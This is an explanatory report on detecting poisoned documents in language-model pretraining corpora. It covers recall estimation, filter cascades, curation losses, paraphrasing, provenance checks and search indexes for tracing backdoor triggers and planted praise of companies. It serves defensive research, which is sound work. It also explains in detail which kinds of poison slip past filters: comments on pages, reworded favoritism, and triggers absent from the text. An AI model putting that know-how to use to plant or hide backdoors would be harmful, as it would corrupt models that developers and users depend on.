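Lawyers also sample the documents that a search did *not* flag, and they call the share of relevant documents among them *elusion*. After a search with 90% recall, the unflagged part of the reference corpus would still hold 25 poisoned documents among nearly 15 billion. A reviewer would have to read about 1.8 billion unflagged documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

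Some legal teams keep searching and resampling until a sample contains nothing relevant. Lewis and colleagues warn that this makes the search look better than it is, because repeating the test makes a lucky pass more likely. If an inadequate search has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

The legal standard is also lower. According to *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022), searches usually find less than 100% of the relevant documents, and courts decide whether the effort was reasonable. A court may accept a search that misses a fifth of the relevant emails. Missing a fifth of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 500, twice the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

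### Seeding the corpus with test documents

Random sampling can't supply enough known poisoned documents, but a developer can write some. The developer adds these *seeds* to the corpus, records where they are, runs the search and counts how many it finds. The developer must then remove all the seeds before training. Software engineers in the 1970s evaluated their testers in much the same way, by adding known bugs to a program.

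If the search finds all *m* seeds, the developer can be 95% confident that recall on documents of that kind is at least:

0.05^(1/*m*), or roughly 1 − 3/*m*

If the search finds all 300 seeds, this gives a recall of at least 99%. Confirming the recall levels in the removal table takes six seeds for 60%, 74 for 96% and 748 for 99.6%, and the search must find every one. If the search misses some, the guarantee weakens quickly. Lewis and colleagues calculate that finding 45 of 50 seeds supports a recall of only 80%.

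The seeds have to pass through the whole search. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors who want to test only the review software and not the keyword search that comes before it. If a keyword list keeps only half the poisoned documents and a classifier then finds 95% of those, the recall of the whole search is 47.5%, but testing the classifier alone would give 95%. The people running the search also shouldn't know which documents are seeds. If they adjust the filter after seeing which seeds it missed, they need new seeds for the next test.

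A bigger problem is that seeds may not resemble the real poison. Airports have long faced the same problem, since many of them project stored images of weapons onto X-ray images of luggage to measure how often security officers notice them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport noticed 88% of the projected weapons. But when 51 officers rated a sample of 600 such images, they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying where no attacker would hide it. The 88% may therefore overstate how many real weapons the officers would notice.

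Seeds can also change how people search. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce those misses. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and they found more of the rare Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays with a known target and gave feedback. With two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the extra displays. If reading flagged documents works similarly, reviewers who keep seeing gibberish seeds will get better at spotting gibberish, but not necessarily at spotting planted praise for a company.

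The same limit applies to automatic filters. Finding all 300 gibberish seeds shows that the filter catches that sort of gibberish, and adding more of the same seeds only makes that estimate more precise. The developer could instead have people who haven't seen the filter write seeds in ten different styles, and calculate recall separately for each. With 30 seeds per style, finding all of them supports a recall of at least about 90% for that style. The lowest of the ten figures would matter most, since an attacker can choose the style that the filter handles worst, though an attacker might also use a style that wasn't tested.

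### Comparing two searches

Recall can also be estimated without seeds, by running two searches and seeing how much their finds overlap. This method is called *capture-recapture*, because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to any search for a finite number of items. If search A finds *A* items, search B finds *B*, and both find *AB* of the same ones, the estimated total is:

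total ≈ *A* × *B* / *AB*

Suppose search A finds 150 poisoned documents and search B finds 120, with 72 in common. Search A found 72 of B's 120, or 60%, so its recall is probably about 60%. If its 150 documents are about 60% of the total, the corpus contains about 250. Together the two searches found 198 different documents, which leaves about 52 that neither found.

Webster and Kemp give an example from a medical literature review. One author found 177 relevant papers and the other found 265, with 171 in common, so they found 271 distinct papers between them. Using a refined version of the formula, Webster and Kemp estimate that the number both authors missed is about four. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related estimate to decide when reviewers have found enough to stop, and this worked well in simulations.

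The method counts only confirmed finds, so somebody must first separate the poisoned documents from the false alarms. If neither search finds any poison, or the two have no finds in common, the formula gives no usable estimate, but seeding still works.

It also assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to catch the same easy documents, they overlap more and the estimated total is too low. If the overlap in the example above were 100 instead of 72, the formula would give a total of 180, and the 170 documents found would look like 94% of the poison. If the true total were still 250, they would be 68% of it. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they combine disease registers, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can check whether any two depend on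 each other.

A third search doesn't help with poison that none of the searches can detect. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails most badly when some items are much harder to find than others. Suppose the attacker had planted the 250 documents in the example plus another 1,000 that read like ordinary news articles, which neither search could recognize. The overlap would be the same and the formula would still give 250, although the two searches had found only 16% of the 1,250 poisoned documents.

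## What it costs to read every document, and what filters catch

A developer can afford to have a small language model read every document in a pretraining corpus. This adds between a fraction of 1% and about 7% to the compute needed for training, depending on the size and design of the large model being trained. Running the strongest models over a whole corpus costs far more. Accuracy is the harder problem, because the best-documented filters were built to detect something other than poison, and the few built for poison have had mixed results on much smaller datasets.

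### The price of a full pass

When a model reads a token, it uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition. A reader with *P* parameters therefore needs about 2*PD* operations to read *D* tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, because the model must also work out how to change each parameter. If the developer trains a model with *M* parameters on the same corpus, then:

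cost of reading / cost of training = 2*PD* / 6*MD* = *P* / 3*M*

Reading the 15 trillion tokens of the reference corpus with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so reading every document adds 0.67% to the training compute.

*M* counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use a fraction of their parameters at a time. If the 400-billion-parameter model uses 40 billion per token, the same reader adds 6.7%.

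To convert operations into money, we need a realistic hardware speed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured 558 trillion operations per second on each Nvidia H100 chip, or 56% of the advertised maximum, while training 6.9-billion-parameter models. At that speed, the 8-billion-parameter reader would need about 119,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or five days on 1,000 chips.

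H100 rental prices vary. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $5.19 an hour in US regions in August 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a newer AWS price of $5.97. The market index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* is lower, at $2.82.

A developer can also pay for a commercial model by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for batches of requests that can wait. The table uses the discounted rates for three current models, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

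| Reader | Price | Cost of reading 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, market index | $2.82 per GPU-hour | $340,000 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, AWS in August | $5.19 per GPU-hour | $620,000 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, AWS in October | $5.97 per GPU-hour | $710,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 per million tokens | $750,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1 per million tokens | $15 million |
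| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 per million tokens | $60 million |

The commercial figures include only the cost of processing the documents' text. A 200-token instruction and a ten-token verdict for each document would add about $190,000 to the Haiku bill.

Renting the chips to train the 400-billion-parameter model would cost about $93 million, assuming the same hardware speed and AWS's August price. Having Fable 5.2 read the whole corpus would cost about two-thirds as much, so few developers would use a model of this class to do it.

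As models and their training corpora grow, the reader accounts for a smaller share of the training cost but produces more false alarms to review. If the developer trains a model five times as large on five times as many documents, the 8-billion-parameter reader adds only 0.13% to the cost of training. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, however, it flags 75 million clean documents instead of 15 million.

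### Sending on only the suspicious documents

A *cascade* is a series of filters in which each one examines only the documents flagged by the cheaper one before it. A full cascade could have five stages:

1. *Rules* check for listed words, patterns or web addresses. They run on ordinary processors and cost almost nothing per document.
2. *A small text classifier* adds up weights for the words and short phrases in a document. It learns the weights from labeled examples. A common choice is fastText.
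3. *An embedding classifier* uses a small neural network to convert the document into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and then scores those numbers. It can recognize a topic even when the wording is new.
4. *A language-model judge* reads the document with written instructions about what to flag. It can apply a definition for which nobody has labeled examples.
5. *A person* reviews whatever is left, ideally with a record of where each document came from.

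O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter to remove text related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers, which gave a list of 6,178 terms after checking. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a small neural network, ModernBERT-Large, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. Of the 410 million pretraining documents, 8.42% went to the network. With the network's threshold at 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94%. The team used language models to prepare training examples, but EleutherAI, the non-profit lab that co-led the work, notes in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that the main filtering run didn't need one.

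Applying these proportions to the reference corpus, and assuming that a language-model judge would flag 1% of what reaches it, gives the following:

| Stage | Documents examined | Documents passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 15 billion | 1.26 billion |
| Small neural network | 1.26 billion | 141 million |
| Language-model judge | 141 million | 1.4 million |
| People | 1.4 million | |

With Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the third stage would cost about $140,000, compared with $15 million for the whole corpus. The last stage still has too many documents to read by hand. At one minute each, they would take one person about 12 years of full-time work.

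O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their cascade of filters took 0.83% of the operations needed to train one of their models. About 70% of that went into preparing examples and training the small network, so running the filters took about 0.25% of the operations needed to train the model.

Filtering looks less favorable when measured in hardware time. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train a model. Some chips may have been idle during the keyword stage, and small networks often use large chips inefficiently. At the same pace, filtering the reference corpus would take about 79,000 GPU-hours, two-thirds of the estimate for a full pass with an 8-billion-parameter reader. The full-pass estimate may itself be too low, since it assumes that the reader runs as efficiently as a well-tuned training run.

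A cascade saves money, but each added stage lowers recall. If each of the four automatic stages catches 90% of the poison that reaches it, the whole cascade catches 66%. That would barely be enough against 250 documents planted to create a gibberish backdoor, and far too little against 2,500.

The keyword stage is the weakest point when the searcher doesn't know what the poison is about. Hu and colleagues point out that some of their poisoned documents stated the planted rule in ordinary prose and used an ordinary file path as the trigger. Such documents contain little that a filter for known signatures or odd text would catch.

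### Filters trained to find dangerous knowledge

The best-documented pretraining filters remove information about weapons. The filters' developers knew the subject in advance and could collect or generate examples of it, which made their task much easier than finding poisoned documents whose content is unknown.

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% on test documents. Its precision was 58% on a test set drawn from existing research collections, and 44% when the team added web pages. About a third of the test documents were about the target subject, so at 44% precision the list wrongly flagged about 69% of the others.

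That false-alarm rate is so high because the team chose difficult clean documents, including ordinary biology papers and web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. In the pretraining corpus, the list flagged only 8.42% of documents, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 8%. So multiplying a published false-alarm rate by 15 billion makes sense only if the test documents resemble the corpus.

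As intended, the filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the target subject, from 43% to between 34% and 37%, where guessing gives 25%. The filtered models also resisted learning the subject when the team fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of related text. A model probably needs many documents to learn a scientific subject, so the few that a filter misses may do little harm. But a backdoor can need only a few hundred documents in total.

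Anthropic ran a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers by their *F1 score*, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Anthropic scanned it with the small model.

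An F1 score of 0.94 is good for a classifier but far too low for finding rare poisoned documents. If half the test documents were harmful, and precision and recall were equal, that score would mean a false-alarm rate of 6%. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag 900 million clean documents in the reference corpus.

The team also tried a cascade in which Sonnet reviewed the documents that the small model had flagged. Based on the test scores, this should have been an improvement, but removing the documents that both models flagged slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the test documents, which language models had written, and that a short instruction may not capture what counts as harmful as well as labeled examples do. Someone who tests a poison filter on poison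 written by a language model could be misled in the same way.

Filtering with the small model alone, the team reduced accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%, with no significant loss on other tests. They read samples of the flagged documents and confirmed that these contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. This check can reveal poor precision but not the harmful documents that the filter missed.

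### Filters tested on poison

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter built to find poisoned training examples. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter averaged 98.4% recall and a 5.4% false-alarm rate, and its recall never fell below 90%. Three other filters averaged between 7.4% and 46.9% recall on the same datasets.

If *TraceGuard* performed this well on a text corpus, it would be useful for removing poisoned documents. It would miss about four of 250, or 40 of 2,500, and would also remove about one clean document in 19. That is about 810 million clean documents, so it would flag far too many for people to review by hand. The tests used multimodal data, which combines text with another medium such as images, so the figures may not hold for plain web pages.

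Results on text are worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean fine-tuning examples. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best one had an F1 score of 0.378, with 39% recall and 37% precision. Another had 40% recall but only 2% precision, about the same precision as picking examples at random. The poisoned examples looked like normal questions and answers on the dataset's subject, so a filter for unusual examples had little to detect.

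Having a language model read each document may not solve this either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied Poison Fountain, a web service built by opponents of AI to feed web crawlers plausible text and code that contain deliberate errors. Three researchers checked 322 documents from the service and found errors in 68% of them. Their agreement on which documents were defective was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Six language models given the same instructions had agreement with the human labels of between 0.16 and 0.57.

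A judge that can't reliably spot factual and programming errors will probably also have trouble spotting a backdoor or planted praise. The tasks are different, since a poisoned document can be accurate and suspect only in its purpose.

### What ordinary curation removes

Developers already filter their corpora for quality, and this removes some poison by accident. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated how much filtering removes when the poison is placed in public comments on web pages. They simulated each insertion by replacing existing comments in archived copies of pages, so no test text went onto the live web.

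The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. They then put the altered pages through the processing steps used for Olmo 3. Text extraction, which turns the code of a web page into plain text, kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Of the pages that still contained them, 5.5% survived filtering:

| Filtering step | Share of remaining pages that survived |
|---|---|
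| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and addresses | 28.8% |
| English-language checks | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All three together | 5.5% |

Removing duplicate documents made no difference. The estimated chance that an insertion attempted on a randomly chosen page would end up in the final corpus is 0.13% (3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%).

The filters removed 94.5% of pages with planted text, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with their original comments. They were rejecting web pages in general and could barely tell planted comments from sincere ones. Rewording the planted text over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly increase survival. This suggests that survival depends mostly on the rest of the page.

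Curation still removes poisoned documents, which matters if a backdoor needs a certain number of them. But a developer can't treat curation as a search with 94.5% recall, because an attacker can expect these losses and plant more documents. The 250 documents in the reference corpus are those left after curation.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the same weakness in four other sets of public curation rules. The StarCoder2 rules, which select program code, kept 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers had found errors in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code before filtering, and 65.2% of the code that remained was defective, so the filter removed very few of the errors.

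Results for text depended on the rules:

| Curation rules | Poison Fountain text kept | Raw web pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain text passed the C4 and FineWeb filters more often than raw web pages did, partly because only 28% of the raw pages were in English. Its low pass rate under DCLM doesn't show that DCLM's rules detect poison, since they also rejected nearly all the raw pages. Most removals of Poison Fountain text came from one rule about how many words contain letters, and that rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often.

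Measures of fluency didn't help filter out the poison. Poison Fountain text had a median perplexity of 31, lower than the 42 of the curated web text in FineWeb, so a filter that removes improbable text would be more likely to keep the poison than the curated text. DCLM's quality classifier, applied directly, accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

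The team also tested three published sets of poisoned examples known to affect models. The curation rules kept the poisoned examples at nearly the same rate as their clean counterparts, with differences of at most 6.4 percentage points.

### Rewriting documents instead of rejecting them

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in better prose before training on it. This can damage planted text without anyone having to find it. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into web documents that had passed all the filters, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph, and checked what was left:

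| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition of earlier text after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one entity is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore looks promising against backdoors that depend on an exact string. In the third case, the harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but usually without the trigger, so a model would have had far fewer examples from which to learn the backdoor. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often.

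Paraphrasing is much weaker against entity favoritism, because a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve the claims in a text. About two-thirds of the planted claims survived. If 250 documents each contained such a claim, around 163 would still contain it after rewriting.

Rewriting also costs more than reading because the model has to produce a new version of every document. At Haiku 5.5's batch prices, reading 15 trillion tokens and writing the same number would cost about $4.5 million, six times as much as reading alone.

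### Narrowing the search by source and date

Content filters use a model to recognize poison from the words alone. A developer can also use records of where a document came from and when it appeared to focus the search on places where an outsider could have added text. Graf and colleagues found comments on only 3.4% of sampled pages. If pages with comments made up the same share of the reference corpus, reading only those with Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $510,000 instead of $15 million. The developer could therefore use a stronger model and would have fewer false alarms to review.

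*Provenance labels* record facts such as a document's web address, the date it was collected and whether the site lets the public post. A developer can give less weight to anonymous sources or examine them more closely. Labels fail when poison appears on a trusted site, or when an insider adds a document under a false label. A site's reputation can also be out of date, since domains change owners. Earlier researchers showed that an attacker could poison a dataset through expired domains that it still referred to, or through edits to Wikipedia.

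*Comment-aware extraction* separates comments from the main text of a page so that a developer can remove them or filter them more strictly. The usual extraction tools keep comments and articles together, and quality filters then score the document as a whole, so a planted comment can pass because the article above it is good. The method requires the original page code, which a developer who starts from a published plain-text corpus may not have. It also misses poison in the article itself, and it doesn't suit forums, where public posts are the main content and removing them all would discard useful text. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately included 1.4 billion tokens from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, in their final training stage.

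*Snapshot comparison* compares copies of the same page from different dates and flags added text. It could reveal a sudden change to an old page, or similar additions to many pages in the same week. But it can't detect poison on a page that the crawler collected only once, or poison already in the earliest copy. It would also raise many false alarms, because sincere users add comments all the time. Graf and colleagues propose checks like this, as well as comment-aware extraction and provenance filtering, but give no error rates for them.

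A *content hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. If a developer records the hash of each document at collection, anyone can later confirm that the document hasn't been altered. An investigator who has one poisoned document can also use its hash to find every exact copy with little computation. Hashes can't show whether a document was already poisoned when the developer collected it, and they miss copies with small changes. Near-duplicate detection can catch some of those copies, but not newly written text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that Common Crawl had archived 14 responses from Poison Fountain, and all 14 were different.

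In the same study, the researchers searched FineWeb by source for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in an endless set of nonsense pages. They knew the address of one such site, and Common Crawl's records listed 36 archived pages from it across two crawls from 2025. They searched the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36 pages, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's record to the second.

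FineWeb's language filter scored that page 98.5% for being English, even though the text made no sense. The researchers could find the page from its address alone, but they knew the address only because someone had disclosed it on Reddit. A covert attacker would not disclose the sites they used, so an investigator would need to find at least one poisoned document before searching for others from the same source.

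## Looking documents up by string or by meaning

A searcher who scans the full corpus for one trigger or suspect has to scan it again after learning of a new one. With an index, the developer processes the corpus once and stores the result in a form that makes lookups fast. Each new query then takes seconds and almost no compute. The searcher still has to choose what to look up, which is usually harder than running the query.

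### Exact strings

A *suffix array* lists every position in a text, sorted by the text that follows each position. In the word "banana", the strings that run from each letter to the end are, in alphabetical order:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

In alphabetical order, the suffixes of "banana" start at letters 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, and those six numbers are the suffix array. The suffixes that begin with "an" ("ana" and "anana") are next to each other in this order, so a program searching for "an" only has to find the first and the last. It finds each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 44 steps even for 15 trillion positions. The number of entries from the first to the last is the number of occurrences, and the entries themselves give the locations.

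*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses suffix arrays to index public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the sorted list. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores and filled 10 terabytes of disk. Counting a phrase's occurrences then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was. The program can also find documents that contain a combination of phrases, such as a product name and either of two slogans.

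An *FM-index* does the same job in less space. For each entry in the sorted list, it stores the character that comes just before it in the text. In "banana", both entries that begin with "n" have an "a" before them, so the program can count two occurrences of "an" without reading the text. It handles longer strings the same way, working from the last character to the first. The stored characters compress well because identical ones tend to cluster. The program can also rebuild the original text from them, so it needs no separate copy. To report where a match occurs, it keeps a small sample of the suffix array and works out the missing entries as needed.

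*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build indexes 44% as large as the text. It indexed 46 terabytes in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine. Queries are slower than with a full suffix array. Counting a short string takes up to 0.4 seconds, counting a 1,000-character string up to 25 seconds, and retrieving a 3,000-character passage up to 4.5 seconds. The paper estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. A developer could therefore index the raw crawl as well as the filtered corpus, and check where a suspicious phrase appeared before filtering.

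Both teams launched public search pages with their systems. The newer page covered two pretraining datasets and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, so outsiders could search those corpora without building their own search system.

### Keywords

An exact-string search misses a document if a single character differs. *BM25*, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords, doesn't require the words to be in any particular order, or even all of them to be present. Each query word that occurs in a document adds this amount to the document's score:

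*w* × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length divided by the average length, and *k* and *b* are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. The weight *w* is roughly the natural logarithm of *N*/*n*, where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word, so rare words have larger weights. In the reference corpus, a word found in 250 documents has a weight of about 18, and one found in 15 million has a weight of about 7. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, because the rest of the formula never exceeds *k* + 1.

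To use BM25 at scale, a search engine keeps a list of the documents that contain each word. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that indexed 35 terabytes of text with the search engine ElasticSearch, using about twice as much storage as the text. Keyword ranking works well for unusual names and technical terms. It can't match "reliable" with "never breaks down", which matters when the poison is praise worded differently in each document.

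### Meaning

Embedding search can make that connection. Like the embedding classifier in a cascade, it turns each passage into a list of numbers, or *vector*. It converts the query the same way and retrieves the passages whose vectors point in the directions closest to the query's.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built such an index for Steerling-8B, a model designed to link each output to concepts and to training text, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Classical *influence functions* estimate how an output would change if a given example were missing from the training data. Madsen and colleagues judged that calculation intractable at their scale, so they retrieve the passages most similar in meaning to the output. They describe the result as a proxy for influence, not a causal account. The simpler method may not always perform worse, since Jiao, Pan and colleagues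 (2025) found in *DATE-LM* that simple baselines can match or beat attribution methods on some tasks.

The Steerling index covers 1.5 trillion tokens in about 11 billion passages. Each passage's vector has 1,024 numbers and would take 4,096 bytes at full precision, so storing them all would take 45 terabytes. Comparing a query with every vector would also be slow. The team therefore uses *approximate nearest-neighbor search*, which divides the vectors into regions and scans only the regions closest to the query. It also replaces each vector with a 64-byte approximation. The finished index takes up 808 gigabytes.

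These shortcuts lose some matches. When the team queried the index with 1,000 passages already in it, the correct passage appeared among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is an easy test, because the query and its target are the same text. In normal use, the query comes from Steerling's internal state, and a small network translates it into the kind of vector the index stores. The test doesn't measure errors in that translation.

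The index's misses lower the recall of the whole search, as an extra stage does in a cascade. If an exact search would return 60% of the poisoned documents and the approximate index loses a tenth of those, overall recall is 54%. The index may also miss many similar documents at once, since they tend to fall into the same region and a search that skips the region misses all of them. Scanning more regions reduces this risk but takes longer.

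A larger problem is that the most similar passage is often not the source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and rewritten versions of them. They asked the models questions about the articles, some plainly worded and some disguised, and tested whether search methods could find the article behind each answer. The collection included decoys that shared the article's subject and style but lacked the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven standard methods placed a correct source in its top ten only 37.3% of the time. A ranking model trained on known pairs of answers and sources reached 52.2%.

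That test used a few thousand articles. A corpus of billions of documents would contain far more similar documents that could fill the top ten places. Someone looking for poison also has no known pairs of answers and sources for training a ranking model, unless they create some by training another model on planted documents.

### What the indexes would cost for the reference corpus

These estimates scale up the published figures in proportion to the amount of text, assuming four bytes of text per token:

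| Index | Storage | Work to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix array, as in infini-gram | 105 terabytes | 21 days on one 128-core machine |
| FM-index, as in infini-gram mini | 26 terabytes | 66 days on one 128-core machine |
| Compressed vectors, as in Steerling | 8 terabytes | 9,000 GPU-hours to compute the vectors |

A developer can split the work across many machines and finish in about a day. The GPU-hours are for an embedding network with 0.6 billion parameters, which needs about a thirteenth as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter reader in the previous section. Steerling's developers needed almost no extra compute for their vectors, because the network that labeled their corpus with concepts had already produced them. Any company that can afford to train on 15 trillion tokens can also afford all three indexes.

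### When the trigger is known

An exact-string index works best when the searcher already knows the trigger. If the trigger is a random string that appears in all 250 poisoned documents and nowhere else, one query returns exactly those documents. If it is an ordinary phrase, the searcher can look for documents that contain both the phrase and part of the planted response.

The string must match what is in the corpus, though. Infini-gram indexes tokens, and the same characters can be split into different tokens depending on the surrounding text. A searcher may therefore need to try several tokenizations of the same string. Infini-gram mini avoids this problem by indexing the raw bytes of the text.

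A trigger can also work without ever appearing in the poisoned text. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models to test ways of recovering triggers. For some models, the poisoned examples contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", but the trigger was "Joe Biden", a phrase that never appeared in them. For others, the trigger was a style of slang, so there was no fixed string to look up.

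*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in the backdoored models it tested, words other than the original triggers also produced the harmful responses. A trigger that a user finds by chance may therefore not be the one the attacker planted. If an exact search finds no matches, that string is absent but the corpus may still be poisoned, so the next step is to search for variants and for text with a similar meaning.

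### When only the favored entity is known

The name of a prominent company is a poor query. If one document in 1,000 mentions the company, a search for its name returns 15 million documents from the reference corpus. Even if all 250 poisoned documents are among them, only one result in 60,000 is poisoned.

The searcher can narrow the results by using phrases from the model's own answers. They ask the model many questions about the company and its rivals, collect the favorable phrases that recur, and search for documents that contain both the company's name and one of those phrases. Suppose a phrase appears in 100 of the 250 poisoned documents and in 15,000 of the clean ones that name the company. One result in 151 is then poisoned, so someone who reads about 450 results at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. At a minute each, this takes about a working day. The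 search misses the 150 poisoned documents that lack the phrase, but finding one poisoned document may lead to the others.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this for the Allen Institute's open models. It finds the longest stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in the training data, which for the largest model was 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It multiplies together the training-data frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which favors long phrases made of unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them with BM25.

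Finding the phrases and retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens, on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disk. When it was released in April 2025, the tool was publicly available for three models and searched both their pretraining and fine-tuning data.

OLMoTrace was designed for curious users, and someone tracing poison would want different settings. If a phrase appears in more than ten documents, the tool shows a random ten. If 250 of 10,000 documents containing a phrase are poisoned, there is a 22% chance that any of the ten shown is poisoned. The tool then ranks documents by relevance to the conversation, and a language model judged 63% of the top-ranked ones relevant. A relevant document didn't necessarily cause the response, and the OLMoTrace paper warns against assuming that the matches did.

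Word-for-word matching also fails when the model rephrases what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed variable and function names. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method. The changed names broke the code into short fragments that many other documents also contained. A model that praises a company in different words each time would cause the same problem. Embedding search handles rewording better, but it would probably return many sincere reviews.

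Running the same query with the names of comparable companies helps, whichever index the searcher uses. If the phrase is about as common in documents about those companies, it is probably standard marketing language. A phrase that is unusually common in documents about one company is a reason to check who published them, though a successful advertising campaign could produce the same pattern.

### When neither is known

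Without a known trigger or entity to search for, the searcher has to extract a query from the model. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on the fact that models memorize some of their training text, which may include poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner extracts memorized text from the model, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. Its developers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It focuses on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

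*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. If that rate is typical, generating about 1,500 texts would give a 95% chance of at least one related text and would take little compute, but a single hit is a weak basis for estimating a rate. Noticing the related text is harder than generating it. The paper's method, which looks for unusual internal activity, ranked the text second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The text also wouldn't have triggered the backdoor, although "Harry Potter" would have been a useful search term.

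Hughes and colleagues instead tried to guess the trigger by inserting each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into some 150 prompts and ranking the candidates by how often the unwanted behavior followed. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered it, but found strings that make models misbehave in general.

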